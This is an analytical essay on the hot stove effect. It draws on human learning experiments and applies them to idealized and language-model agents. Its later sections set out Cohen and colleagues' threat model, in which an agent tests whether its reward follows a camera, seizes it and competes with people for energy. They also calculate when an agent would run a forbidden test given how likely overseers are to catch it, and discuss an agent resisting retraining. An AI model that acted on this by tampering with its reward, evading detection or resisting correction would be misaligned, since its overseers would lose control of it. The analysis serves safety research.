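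### How honest averages become biased

Suppose an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner draws one payoff. If it is positive, the learner draws a second and uses the average of the two as its estimate. If it is negative, the learner stops and keeps the first payoff as its estimate.

Half of all learners get a positive first payoff, and these payoffs average 0.80. The second payoff averages 0, so this group's final estimates average 0.40. The other half get a negative first payoff, which averages −0.80, and never revise it. The average estimate across all learners is therefore

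1/2 × 0.40 + 1/2 × (−0.80) = −0.20,

although the true mean is 0. A quarter of the learners who draw again see their average turn negative, and nobody moves the other way, so 62.5 per cent end up with a negative estimate. None of them has miscalculated or ignored a payoff.

The effect grows if the learner continues this way. Suppose it keeps drawing as long as its average is above 0, the value of a safe alternative, and otherwise switches to the alternative for good.

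| Option's true mean | Learners who drop it after one payoff | Learners who eventually drop it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 47% |
| 1 | 16% | 20% |

Every learner whose option is worse than the alternative eventually finds out and leaves. But nearly half of those whose option is better by 0.5 also leave, and they never return. Under this rule, the only false beliefs that can last forever are those that underrate the option.

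The bias also appears when a learner samples a disappointing option less but doesn't avoid it completely (Denrell, 2020, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*). A firm might prefer graduates of one university but still hire a few from another when it can't fill its vacancies. Denrell gives the example of a learner that draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

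The extra payoffs dilute a lucky start much more than an unlucky one. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. Noisier payoffs make the bias larger. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling, so a firm will eventually correct its estimate of an option it uses less, but not of one it has abandoned.

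### Bayesian learners and late bloomers

These learners trust a single bad payoff as much as an average of ten. A Bayesian learner would give the single payoff less weight. Denrell proves that Bayesian beliefs are correct on average, in the sense that their mean equals the mean of the prior. But he also proves that most Bayesian learners end up with a belief below that mean if payoffs and prior are both normal and a higher first estimate leads to more sampling.

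A variant of the first calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the options' true means are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner knows this. As before, it draws a second payoff only if the first is positive. Its best estimate is half the payoff after one draw, and a third of the sum after two. About 58 per cent of learners finish with a negative estimate, averaging −0.52, and the other 42 per cent finish with a positive one, averaging 0.73, so the average across all learners is zero. Learners with positive estimates move further from the prior because they have seen more evidence than those who stopped early, who allow for having seen only one payoff. In Denrell's simulations, where the learner starts with two payoffs and then draws ten more or one more, the share with negative beliefs is 53.4 per cent, rising to 57.7 per cent when the payoffs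 are noisier.

Denrell describes these learners as underestimating the option. They underestimate it relative to the average option, but when the distributions are normal, a Bayesian learner with an accurate prior is as likely to overrate its own option as to underrate it. Underrating tends to last longer. In the variant above, a learner whose option is really worth 1 has a 16 per cent chance of a negative first payoff, after which it stops sampling and keeps its mistake. A learner whose option is really worth −1 has the same chance of a positive first payoff, but it samples again and may discover its mistake.

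Whether a learner is right on average also depends on its prior. Denrell assumes that the prior matches how good the options really are. A learner that starts out too pessimistic is not guaranteed to be right on average, and it will avoid the evidence that would raise its estimates.

A learner can still develop the bias even if it has the foresight to anticipate it and explore more. Denrell and Le Mens (2020) studied this in the competency trap, in which an organisation keeps using a method it is already good at and never becomes good at one that improves with practice. They compared options with identical expected values, some of which start high and decline with practice while others start low and improve. Even a learner that balances exploration and exploitation optimally comes to prefer the options that start high.

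A workshop that buys two machines might keep using the one that works well at first and put the troublesome one in storage. The staff would notice when the first machine started to wear out, but they wouldn't learn that the second would have run smoothly after a month's practice. Denrell and Le Mens conclude that even optimally designed selection systems will be biased against late bloomers. The Bayes-optimal agent in the first section also missed a late bloomer when it gave up on action 1 before that action began to produce rewards.

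### Beans and bees

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) looked for this asymmetry in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, using a computer game called BeanFest. The player lives on a planet where the only food is beans, which differ in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean adds 10 units of energy and eating a bad one takes away 10. In the first experiment, 88 students saw each of 36 beans three times, and could learn what a bean did only by eating it. When they sorted the beans into good and bad afterwards, they got 77 per cent of the bad ones right but only 61 per cent of the good ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. During the game, they learned to avoid bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate stayed about the same.

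Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 208 students, to test whether the difference between good and bad beans arose simply because bad outcomes make a stronger impression. They told half the students what each rejected bean would have done. The difference vanished in this group but remained in the other, so the missing information had caused it. Full information changed which mistakes students made more than how many they made, because the two groups did equally well overall.

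Two further experiments changed how willing students were to eat the beans. Students accepted 73 per cent of the beans they saw when good beans gave 10 points and bad ones took away 2, but only 63 per cent when good beans gave 2 and bad ones took away 10. The gap between what they learned about bad and good beans was larger in the second case.

Some of the students' negativity came from how they generalised. Even with full information, they tended to call new beans bad when these were equally similar to known good and known bad ones. A learner can therefore know all the past results and still expect too many new cases to be bad.

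People also go wrong by paying attention to too few features. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports a lasting bias of this kind in simulations and an experiment. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Rich and Gureckis (2018) and studies the bias with a beekeeping game. The player sees a bee and decides whether to collect honey from its hive. Collecting earns 1 point if the bee is friendly and loses 3 if it is dangerous. Bees differ in body pattern, wings and legs, but only two of these features determine which bees are dangerous. For example, the dangerous bees might be the ones with both double wings and six legs.

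A player who gets stung by such a bee may decide to avoid all bees with double wings. This rule prevents every sting, which makes it look successful, but half of the bees it excludes are friendly. Over 16 turns, the player earns 8 points instead of the 12 possible with the correct rule. Among 174 adults in the first experiment, 32.2 per cent had fallen into a trap like this after 64 turns, 34.5 per cent had found the correct rule, and the rest followed neither pattern.

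Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 5 per cent of trapped players escaped when they just kept playing. Rich and Gureckis tried giving each example unique features, adding randomness to the outcomes and hiding some features. None of these changes made the trap less common, and some made people worse at learning in general.

### Mistrust

Beliefs about people are among those that matter most to the dispute about AI safety. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) asked whether people underestimate strangers for the same reason that BeanFest players underestimate beans. People discover their mistake when they trust a cheat, but not when they refuse to trust someone honest.

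According to Jeremy Dean's summary of the study, *The Trust Gap*, each of 120 participants had €7.50 and could keep it or hand it to a stranger. If they handed it over, the total grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. Participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to trust each one. They expected 52 per cent to return half, but 80 per cent did. Handing over the €7.50 brings back an average of €7.80 at the expected rate, which is hardly worth the risk, but €12 at the actual rate.

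Some participants learned what a stranger had decided only if they had trusted that stranger, while others learned it every time. Those who always learned the decision raised their estimate to 71 per cent and handed over the money about 70 per cent of the time.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning also tested a group that received no feedback, and full feedback reduced cynicism compared with this group too. That suggests people were already mistrustful when they arrived at the laboratory. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one-sided feedback fails to correct mistrust than that it causes mistrust. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* sums up a rival explanation as "better safe than sorry", meaning that people underrate strangers because misplaced trust is the worse mistake. Both explanations could be partly right, since full feedback removed most, but not all,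 of the gap between 52 and 80 per cent.

People don't always act on their mistrust, however. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews two earlier studies in which participants could hand $5 to a stranger, who then received $20 and could return $10. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 45 per cent in one study and 59 per cent in the other. The true figures were 79 and 90 per cent. Participants also said what odds they would need before risking $5 on a lottery to win $10. By those answers, only 30 per cent should have trusted the stranger, but 64 and 56 per cent did.

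Dunning and colleagues attribute the extra trust to a social norm. People feel they ought to trust a stranger and don't want to insult him by implying that he is dishonest. The norm leads them to test his honesty when their own beliefs give them reason not to, and those tests usually turn out well.

### Managers who have seen a bankruptcy

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The online overview *Hot Stove Effect* describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin (2016) of the career histories of chief executives and finance chiefs. Managers who had worked at a firm that went bankrupt or suffered another financial shock ran their later firms more cautiously, with less debt and less investment.

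This fits the hot stove effect, but it doesn't show that the managers were wrong. A manager who lived through a bankruptcy may have learned something true about debt that luckier colleagues haven't. Cautious firms may also prefer to hire such managers. The BeanFest experimenters can count mistakes because they know which beans are good, but nobody knows how much debt each of these firms should have had.

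The same overview mentions evidence that people take fewer risks as they gain experience. The explanation is that the longer people sample risky options, the more likely they are to have had a bad result from one and stopped trying it. Experienced people may therefore be cautious partly because they have had more time to be unlucky, and only partly because they know more.

### Small samples and rare disasters

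Learning from experience can make people too optimistic as well as too cautious. People tend to judge an option by a handful of past results, and most small samples contain no rare events. Someone who has tried an option 50 times, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each time, has about a 60 per cent chance of never having seen a disaster. They may wrongly believe the option is safe for a long time, even while testing it constantly.

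Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, compared the two tendencies. Forty-two students in Kyoto made 400 choices in each of three problems, seeing only the result of the button they pressed. In the first problem, one button gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and the other always gave 3. The gamble was the better choice, worth 3.2 points on average. A student who relies on small samples will mostly remember getting 4 and favour the gamble, while one who has been put off by a zero will avoid it.

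In earlier experiments with the same problem, Barron and Erev found that people chose the gamble 63 per cent of the time, which suggested that the hot stove effect was weak. Fujikawa's students chose it 48 per cent of the time. He concludes that the hot stove effect matters about as much as reliance on small samples, and that the two roughly cancelled out. In another problem, students chose between a certain 3 points and a gamble that gave 32 points with probability 0.1. Both tendencies make people less likely to choose this gamble, since most small samples miss the prize and a run of zeros puts people off. Students chose it only 22 per cent of the time, although its expected value was again 3.2 points.

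Students varied widely around these averages. In the first problem, six of the 42 students chose the gamble at most twice in 400 turns. Two of the six never tried it, so a bad result can't have put them off. Fujikawa inferred the strength of the hot stove effect from students' choices without measuring their beliefs, and his comparison with the earlier experiments involves different groups of people. His results make it hard to treat the effect as negligible, but they don't show precisely how large it is.

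### What lets learners escape

Fujikawa observes that reliance on small samples is clearest in experiments that control the hot stove effect. Some of these experiments show people the payoff of the option they didn't choose, while others let people sample freely before a choice counts or make them sample every option. Full information also helped in the studies of beans and strangers, and Hayes and colleagues report that it makes learning traps less common.

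Outside the laboratory, people seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, but they can watch others. After the first phase of the bee game, Hayes and colleagues showed players 32 choices attributed to another player, who was in fact invented, but not the outcomes of those choices. Of the trapped players who saw choices that followed the same faulty rule as their own, 93.3 per cent kept that rule. Of those who saw choices that followed the correct rule, nearly 40 per cent went on to find it.

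In a second experiment with 150 adults, trapped players watched someone in a different trap, such as avoiding all bees with six legs. About 30 per cent of these players then discovered the correct rule. The person they watched was also following a wrong rule, but approached bees that the players had been avoiding, which seems to have prompted the players to try them.

Players who had already found the correct rule ignored worse examples. Those who hadn't settled on any rule were more easily influenced, and in the first experiment 48 per cent of those who watched a trapped player ended up in the trap. Other people's experience is also less useful when they have all avoided the same thing. In Denrell's example, if customers avoid a product with bad online reviews and only buyers can write new ones, an unfair early review may go uncorrected for years.

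Circumstances sometimes force a person to test a belief, such as when friends suggest a restaurant the person would never have chosen or a manager assigns an unwelcome task. *The Hot Stove Effect*, a 2023 review chapter, cites research on the benefits of forced experimentation on the London Underground.

Denrell and March found that slow, imprecise or forgetful learning also reduces the bias, because the learner gives up less quickly on options with a bad start. In the first calculation, a learner who judges an option with a true mean of 0.5 after one payoff has a 31 per cent chance of dropping it then. Waiting for two payoffs before judging lowers that chance to 24 per cent. But this learner also takes a second payoff from every bad option, and Denrell and March point out that such protections make people more likely to persist with poor options. That may be acceptable when a poor option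 wastes an afternoon, but not when a second try could be fatal.

### What carries over to idealized agents

The hot stove effect requires only that a learner sample promising options more and learn little about the ones it avoids. A Bayes-optimal agent can meet both conditions, as Denrell and Le Mens's result confirms. Reliance on small samples applies less to such an agent, because it forgets nothing and weighs each result correctly. It can still underrate a rare danger if its prior gives that danger too little probability or if, as Martin and colleagues showed, surviving has made it more confident.

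The number of mistakes people make in these games is a poor guide to how many an idealized agent would make. In the bee game, each of the eight kinds of bee appears eight times in the first phase. If a player knows that bees of the same kind always behave alike, trying an unfamiliar kind once loses 3 points if it is dangerous and leads to 8 points if it is friendly. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the kind is friendly is above 3/11, or about 27 per cent. Half of the bees that trapped players avoid are friendly, so a Bayes-optimal agent with reasonable beliefs would test them and learn which ones are safe.

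If a sting took away 100 points instead of 3, the same agent would leave a bee alone unless it was at least 93 per cent sure that the bee was friendly. It would therefore permanently avoid many harmless bees. This suggests that an idealized agent should correct most of its false fears about minor harms, and that the false fears that last should mostly be about actions it believes could do great damage. This is partly reassuring, because those actions include the ones that really would be catastrophic. But they also include any that the agent wrongly believes to be catastrophic, such as admitting a mistake to its overseers.

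None of these experiments included a seriously dangerous option, since no ethical researcher could offer one. They measure what people lose by avoiding harmless things, but not how many disasters the same habit prevents. This gap tilts the evidence towards critics of incomplete learning, so one shouldn't read too much into the results.

The studies of trust are a more direct warning, because the mistrust they found was common and cost people money. An agent that only maximised expected reward would also lack the norm that leads people to trust strangers even when they expect to lose money by it. If it thought, like the average participant in the first of the two $5 studies, that a stranger had a 45 per cent chance of returning $10, it would expect to get back $4.50 for its $5. It might still trust a few strangers to see what they did if it had many such exchanges ahead, but with only one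 or two left it would keep the money and go on underestimating them.

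## Whether an advanced agent needs to try an action to learn about it

A person who never trusts strangers could become less cynical, without risking any money, by reading Fetchenhauer and Dunning's study, in which 80 per cent of the strangers returned half the money. The classical results about incomplete learning leave out this possibility. Rothschild's seller learns about a price only by charging it, and the two-action agent learns about action 1 only by taking it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which covers agents with limited computing power, makes the same assumption. Each hypothesis in the theory recommends an action and promises a reward for it. An agent can go on rejecting a hypothesis forever only if it keeps testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended action and gets much less than the promised reward.

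Real agents have sources of information other than trying an action. If these are good enough, an advanced agent could correct its false beliefs without dangerous experiments. That would weaken the case that incomplete learning is dangerous, but also the case that it is a safeguard, because the agent would lose false fears that had been holding it back.

### Learning about an option without choosing it

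*Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) studies an agent that can investigate one option while using another, as a government might study a new policy while the old one stays in force. The agent has two projects, each either good or bad. At every moment it chooses which one to use and how to divide its attention between them. Attention to a project sometimes brings conclusive news that it is good, or that it is bad.

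Lizzeri and colleagues prove that if the agent can give even a small part of its attention to a project it isn't using, it will end up using the best one. Suppose full attention to the unused project would bring news once every 50 steps on average, and the agent gives it 5 per cent of its attention. News then arrives about once every 1,000 steps, and the agent has a 95 per cent chance of receiving some within 3,000 steps.

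Good news about an option the agent avoids removes a false fear, and bad news about one it finds tempting removes a false hope. If bad news would normally arrive faster than good news, an agent that hears nothing becomes more optimistic. This optimism is reasonable if somebody would have noticed and reported a problem, but otherwise it is a false hope. The theorem also requires that news can arrive. If nothing the agent can observe depends on what the untried action would do, the agent can't learn about that action by observation.

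Reading can remove an agent's false fears and false hopes about an action, as long as somebody has tried it and written down what happened. But the records may be lopsided. Engineers write long reports about spillways that failed and very little about spillways that opened normally, so an agent that controls a dam could become more afraid of opening the gates the more it read. It can correct for this if it understands why people write such reports.

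An agent that watches others also sees the cases where an action does no harm, so watching is particularly good at removing false fears. Watching can remove a false hope about a dangerous action only if somebody else takes the action and suffers the consequences. If those consequences would also destroy the observer, watching is no better than trying the action.

An agent can first try an action in a simulation, using a model of the world. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen contrasts this with evolution, which can test a trait only in real people and so hasn't had time to adapt them to a world with sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could train an agent for such a situation before it arose. Simulation corrects mistakes about what the agent's own knowledge implies. For example, the dam agent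 might work out from the water pressure and the strength of the concrete that the spillway will hold. But if the model wrongly predicts that an action will turn out badly or well, the simulation will repeat the error.

Many copies of an agent could also pool their experience, so one copy's discovery could remove a false fear or hope from all of them. Falling computing costs could make it practical to run many copies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if recent trends continue, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold over ten years. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIs built from the same base model tend to act alike in similar situations. If every copy has the same prior and the same shared evidence, they will all decline the same test, and their pooled records will have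 the same gap as one agent's.

Trying an action on a small, reversible scale can provide much of the information with little of the danger. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a design for language-model agents based on explicit tests. The agent stores each piece of knowledge as a claim that a certain action, under a certain condition, will have a certain observable result, along with a recipe for testing the claim. It can't rely on an untested claim in its work, but it can use one to choose an experiment. For example, if the agent finds that heating compound X above about 80 °C decomposes it, the agent extends the claim to other compounds only when it has evidence from them.

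This narrowness is useful because a small test may not resemble the full action. Opening the spillway slightly could remove the dam agent's false fear, since the dam would still be standing. A false hope is harder to remove this way. The hospital agent could delete one old backup, restore it the next day and hear no complaints, but it would learn little about what happens when somebody needs a backup that no longer exists.

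### Beliefs that fit everything the agent has seen

Some false beliefs can survive all of these methods. Suppose world-model A is true, and world-model B agrees with it about everything except what happens when this particular agent takes one particular action. Until the agent takes that action, both models predict everything it sees equally well, so the odds between them don't change. Reports of others taking the action safely don't help, however many there are, because B predicts those reports too and makes an exception only for this agent. A simulation based on B includes the same exception. A small test can't refute B either if the exception applies only to the full action.

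The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to a world-model like B. False hopes can have the same structure, as with the agent that expects good things if someone blows up the sun.

An agent with an ordinary prior has some protection, because B is more complicated than A. AIXI's prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a 20-bit exception makes B start out about a million times less probable than A. The agent can never reduce that probability further without taking the action, but it may not need to. Whether such a small probability changes what the agent does depends on how much the agent could gain or lose.

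### What a test is worth

The following numbers are an illustration. An agent earns 0.5 per step and has an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, which it counts equally. An untried strategy has a 1 per cent chance of adding 0.3 to the agent's reward at every step. A test would show whether it works and would cost the agent 0.5. The test could also ruin the agent, which would cost it the 500 units it would otherwise have earned. If the probability of ruin is r, the test changes the agent's expected total reward by

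0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.5 − 500r = 2.5 − 500r.

An agent tests if it puts r below 0.5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, for example, it expects to gain 2 units from testing, while at 1 per cent it expects to lose 2.5 units, so it refrains.

Very little evidence would change the first agent's decision. A document slightly more than twice as likely to exist if the strategy is safe than if it isn't would lower the agent's estimate from 1 per cent to below the threshold. An exception of the kind in world-model B would have a probability below 0.4 per cent if it took eight or more extra bits to describe, so it wouldn't stop the agent.

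One might expect a more patient agent to accept much more risk, because it has longer to benefit from a discovery. But it also has more to lose:

| Effective horizon in steps | Expected gain from the strategy | Loss from ruin | Highest risk of ruin the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 50 | None, because even a safe test isn't worth its cost |
| 1,000 | 3 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 5,000 | 0.59% |
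| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 500,000 | Just under 0.6% |

Patience raises the expected gain and the loss from ruin in the same proportion. What the agent gives up to run the test stays the same, and soon becomes negligible by comparison. A patient agent will therefore run many harmless tests that an impatient one would skip, but in this example it won't accept a risk of ruin above 0.6 per cent, however patient it is.

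A safer test has a much larger effect. Suppose the agent that puts r at 1 per cent can try the strategy in a sealed copy of its working environment. This uses 2 units instead of 0.5, but lowers the risk of ruin to 0.01 per cent. The test is now worth 3 − 2 − 0.05 = 0.95 units, so the agent runs it, even though it still puts r at 1 per cent.

Sharing results among copies can also change how much risk is worth accepting. If 100 copies care about their total reward, a discovery by one of them has an expected value of 300 units instead of 3. If the test can ruin only the copy that runs it, the group should accept a risk of almost 60 per cent. But if a failure would lead the overseers to switch off every copy, the loss is also 100 times as large, and the acceptable risk falls back to just under 0.6 per cent.

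In this calculation, ruin means a loss to the agent, so a test that would ruin someone else without affecting the agent's reward counts as perfectly safe.

### A cheap test of where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent will lose little by testing what its reward depends on. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

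The agent's experience fits two explanations of its reward, which may depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. The first explanation would lead the agent to improve the world, and the second to take control of the camera. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Cohen and Hutter write that a rational agent should test both possibilities "if that can be done without risking much reward".

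The test would show that reward depends on what the camera sees. The agent would then guard the camera against people, asteroids and anything else that could interfere, to be as sure as possible of a reward of 1 forever. It could always use more energy to make the camera a little safer, so it would compete with people for energy they need to survive.

In the interview, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the argument:

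1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Experimenting costs it relatively little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would probably let it take over.
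6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen thinks the fourth assumption is very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little reward. The earlier calculation supports him if the gain is large. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 10 per cent and, if that explanation is right, controlling the camera would raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per step for 1,000 steps. Its expected gain is then 50 units. If the agent loses 1 unit of reward by covering the camera once, it should do so unless it thinks the chance of being switched off for trying is above 9.8 per cent.

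The agent may not have to experiment. If a smudge on the lens makes the camera misread 0.8 as 0.3, and the agent receives a reward of 0.3, it has learned that its reward doesn't follow the number on the box. An overseer who prevents the agent from testing the camera can't rule out an accident that gives it the same information.

One interviewer suggested that designers could hold a number written on paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such numbers don't count. Cohen answered that the designers would need some way to mark those rewards as invalid, such as pressing a button. This wouldn't rule out the explanation that reward follows what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. He thought enough complications of this kind might make the camera explanation too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like researchers to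 look into it.

He also describes agents for which the argument fails. The simple explanation for a chess program's reward is that it gets reward for winning. The alternative, that it is on a planet where a computer evaluates its games, is so much more complex that the program wouldn't spend any effort testing it. For a short-sighted agent, a test may use up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent doesn't plan the way the second assumption requires.

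The fifth assumption could fail if designers sealed the agent and its operator in a room together. The agent would produce only text and would care only about rewards it received before the operator left. Cohen thinks a secure version of this setup is probably possible. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, but it would have no reason to influence what the operator did after leaving.

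Training for reward also doesn't automatically produce an agent that knows how to experiment. *Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that had to find out whether a written claim about how their world worked was true. Agents trained end to end with deep reinforcement learning did not learn to produce the necessary evidence, even in simple worlds. This result is too old to be strong evidence about current systems, but it shows that the first two assumptions need to be supported by evidence of how an agent actually behaves.

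### Agents that may not want reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether a trained agent would care what its reward depends on. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward reinforces whatever led the agent to earn it and doesn't automatically become the agent's goal.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot works out that the button causes this reinforcement. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, because its training has never reinforced seeking the button.

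The robot may even have a reason to avoid pressing the button. If pressing it reinforced button-pressing, the robot would come to care about the button and stop putting rubbish away. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish wouldn't want that. Turner compares this to a person refusing a drug they know would be extremely rewarding.

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so a generally capable agent won't explore that thoroughly. It may therefore never have the experiences that would turn it into a reward-seeker.

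The robot can know exactly what the button does and still leave it alone, so reading, simulation and safer tests wouldn't remove its restraint. But the same motive could make it resist correction. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope writes in a note to the essay that an AI would probably want to control the button to stop others from changing its values in ways it didn't approve of. If the robot had learned to throw away important papers along with the rubbish, it might try to prevent the retraining that would fix the problem.

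Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, without having it plan with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition, but he doubts that training leads to agents like AIXI. He therefore disputes whether the argument about the camera applies to the agents people will build, without refuting it for idealized agents.

Cohen replies that a capable agent must sometimes find out what its goal is while it works. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another needs some sign of whether it is doing well, such as the score on the screen. The agent can interfere with that sign, whatever people call it. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to.

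An agent with fixed habits may avoid tampering, but it will also be less capable. The interviewers mention a game in which a star always appears on the right during training. An agent might learn to go right instead of to the star, and then fail when the star is on the left. Cohen says a better agent would try the more plausible goal, see whether it was rewarded and adjust. He therefore expects more advanced agents to treat what their reward depends on as an open question.

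Turner replies to arguments of this kind that selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will pursue reward. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but they mostly care about other things. Cohen agrees that this has been true of evolution so far, but expects training algorithms to discard less successful policies much faster and to use simulated situations that evolution couldn't.

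Turner also mentions two conditions that could make reward-seeking more likely. The first is training on many different tasks, because every task may reinforce thoughts about reward, while a task-specific skill is reinforced only by its own task. The second, which he had not yet analysed, is learning from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, as language models do. Such a model may already know what reward is, so the later training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner's argument is therefore less reassuring for language models than for a robot that discovers the button only after it has learned to care about rubbish.

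*Two notions of a goal*, an online reply to Turner, distinguishes learning from acting. If developers stop training an agent before releasing it, the agent can no longer acquire new goals through reinforcement. It therefore has no reason to fear that pressing a button will change what it cares about, but it may also receive no reward from which to learn what its reward depends on. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, learns and acts at the same time, so both Cohen's and Turner's arguments apply to it.

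### Whether restraint shrinks as capability grows

Agents that hold back out of ignorance should do so less as they become more capable. A more capable agent learns more from the same documents, builds more accurate simulations and thinks of safer tests. It will therefore lose many false fears about ordinary actions, including some that made it less useful or led it to hide its mistakes.

The risk of being caught may be the deterrent that weakens fastest as agents become more capable. Suppose ruin in the earlier calculation means that the overseers notice a forbidden test and switch the agent off. An agent they would catch 1 per cent of the time refrains, but a more skilful agent they would catch only 0.1 per cent of the time runs the test. The overseers are equally strict in both cases, and both agents correctly predict what they would do. Cohen expects agents that can't take over to behave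 well, because misbehaving would get them switched off. If he is right, good behaviour in weaker agents is poor evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

Other kinds of restraint may last. An agent that correctly believes an action would destroy it will usually become more certain of this as it learns more. The kind of agent Turner describes may leave its reward button alone no matter how capable it becomes, but it is only as safe as the values it protects.

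A more capable agent can also take new actions, including some that nobody has tried. Suppose an agent designs a microbe to clean up a polluted river. There are no records of anyone releasing this microbe and no other agents to watch, and a simulation will include whatever the agent has misunderstood about the river. Even a small release may be impossible to reverse. If the agent wrongly believes that the microbe is harmless, it may not discover the mistake through reading, simulation or testing before it acts.

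## How language-model agents explore, avoid and test

The agents in the earlier sections calculate whether a test is worth making. Most AI agents in use today are built on language models, which have no part designed to do that calculation. The model reads a transcript of its instructions, its past actions and their results, then writes its next action as text. A program called a harness carries out the action and adds the result to the transcript. The model may reason in writing about what it could learn from a test, but it may also continue a familiar pattern. Results about Bayes-optimal agents apply to it only to the extent that it behaves like one.

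Some of a language-model agent's tendency to explore comes from its training text, in which people try things, give up and warn one another. Random sampling adds variety, because the harness draws each token according to probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common. Sampling is closer to ε-greedy exploration than to a planned test, because the randomness doesn't steer the agent towards the actions whose results are most uncertain.

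Developers also train these agents by reinforcement learning in practice environments, which they reset after every run. Suppose doing a job slowly always scores 0.8, while doing it fast scores 1 in 95 per cent of runs but wipes the machine and scores 0 in the rest. Working fast averages 0.95, so training reinforces it. In an office where nobody replaces the machine, an agent with 1,000 jobs ahead would score 800 by working slowly. If it worked fast, it would finish an average of about 19 jobs before wiping the machine. A Bayes-optimal agent that understood this would work slowly, but a trained agent may keep working fast because training rewarded it.

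Training for reward can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three environments with no task and up to 100 steps to find out what they could. A small model, Qwen3-4B, found 28.5 per cent of what there was to discover. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, it found 18.8 per cent.

### Settling early

Researchers often study exploration with bandit problems like the one Rothschild's seller faced. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) described such problems to language models in text, with options that each gave a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed probability, a design that *DORA Explorer* (2026) reuses. Early on, models often stopped choosing the best option and never returned to it. Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its results. Schmied and colleagues (2025) found that small models also settled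 on an option too early, and that they often described a good strategy without following it.

Those models are old, but more recent studies report similar habits. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose between two options that each gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, or between one that gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and one that did so 25 per cent of the time. The models learned slowly from their results but chose almost deterministically. Raising the temperature mainly changed how their behaviour looked, and the underlying strategy stayed rigid. Sticking to one of two equally good options loses nothing, but the models couldn't know in advance that the options were equal.

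*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether an option's name can stop a model from trying the others. The models chose between three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Some runs used meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", while others used "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either accurately or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows how much reward each agent lost when each option always gave the same reward, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

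| Agent | Meaningless labels | Accurate labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1, a standard algorithm that ignores labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over ten turns, an agent that tries each option once and then keeps choosing the best has a loss of 0.15. With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the option called "Highest", although it gave the lowest reward. When the task was recommending clothes, OLMo's loss with swapped labels reached 1.00.

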